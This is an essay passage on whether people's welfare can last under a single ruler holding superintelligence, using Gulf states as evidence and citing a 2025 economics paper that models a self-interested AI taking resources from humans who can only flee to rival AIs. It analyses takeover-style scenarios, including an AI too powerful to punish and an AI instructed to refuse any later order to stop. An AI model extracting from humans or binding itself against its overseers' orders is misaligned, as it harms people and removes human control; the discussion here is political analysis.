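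Freedom to criticise helps to protect welfare because rulers learn about problems and come under pressure to fix them. A controller could probably use superintelligence to find out which clinics were short of medicine without newspapers, but it would not make him care. If he did not mind workers going unpaid, superintelligence would not help people like the unpaid migrant workers in Bahrain who were too frightened to talk to a journalist.

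People who can organise have even more influence. The Saudi king restored state employees' allowances in April 2017, possibly in part because activists were calling for protests. If so, citizens protected their incomes through a threat that the government could not yet eliminate. A controller who could prevent every protest would not have to make such concessions.

Freedom to leave can restrain even a ruler whom nobody can resist. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models this with a self-interested AI that takes what it wants from humans. The AI is so strong that trying to punish it is never worthwhile, but people may be able to flee to territory controlled by another AI. Let H be what they lose each year by staying and f what they lose each year after they flee, and let δ be the weight they give to next year compared with this one. They lose H in the year they leave,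 so they flee if

−H − (f × δ) ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ −H ÷ (1 − δ)

which simplifies to H ≥ f. If staying costs 10 a year and living elsewhere costs 6, people leave. AIs that want to keep people therefore have to compete by taking less from them.

Gulf governments have tried to make leaving harder and riskier. Saudi travel bans stop former prisoners from leaving, and governments target people already abroad with spyware, threats against their relatives and the loss of their nationality. Exiles such as Al-Masarir have still found some protection because Saudi Arabia does not control British courts. If a single controller ruled the whole world, people would have no other country to flee to.

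In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, an AI that is patient enough takes only part of what humans produce each year, even when they cannot leave, because people who lose everything have less reason to produce more. This protects them only while they make something the AI wants. A human controller whose machines did all the work would not have this selfish reason to hold back, so people would depend on his goodwill.

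The Gulf states are the strongest evidence that welfare can last without political freedom. Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE have provided generously for their citizens for decades under hereditary rulers whom nobody could vote out. But those rulers needed officials and soldiers, and had some reason to fear their relatives and popular unrest. Their record does not show how long the benefits would have lasted without these pressures.

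A controller who wanted to reassure people could order his AI to keep supporting everyone and to refuse any later order to stop. This would be safer than any other promise only if he could not cancel the instruction. He would then have given up some of his control, much as Norway's government accepts that a court can make it pay a pension. That could make welfare secure without elections or a free press. But unless the instruction also protected people from punishment, he could still imprison critics while they continued to receive support.
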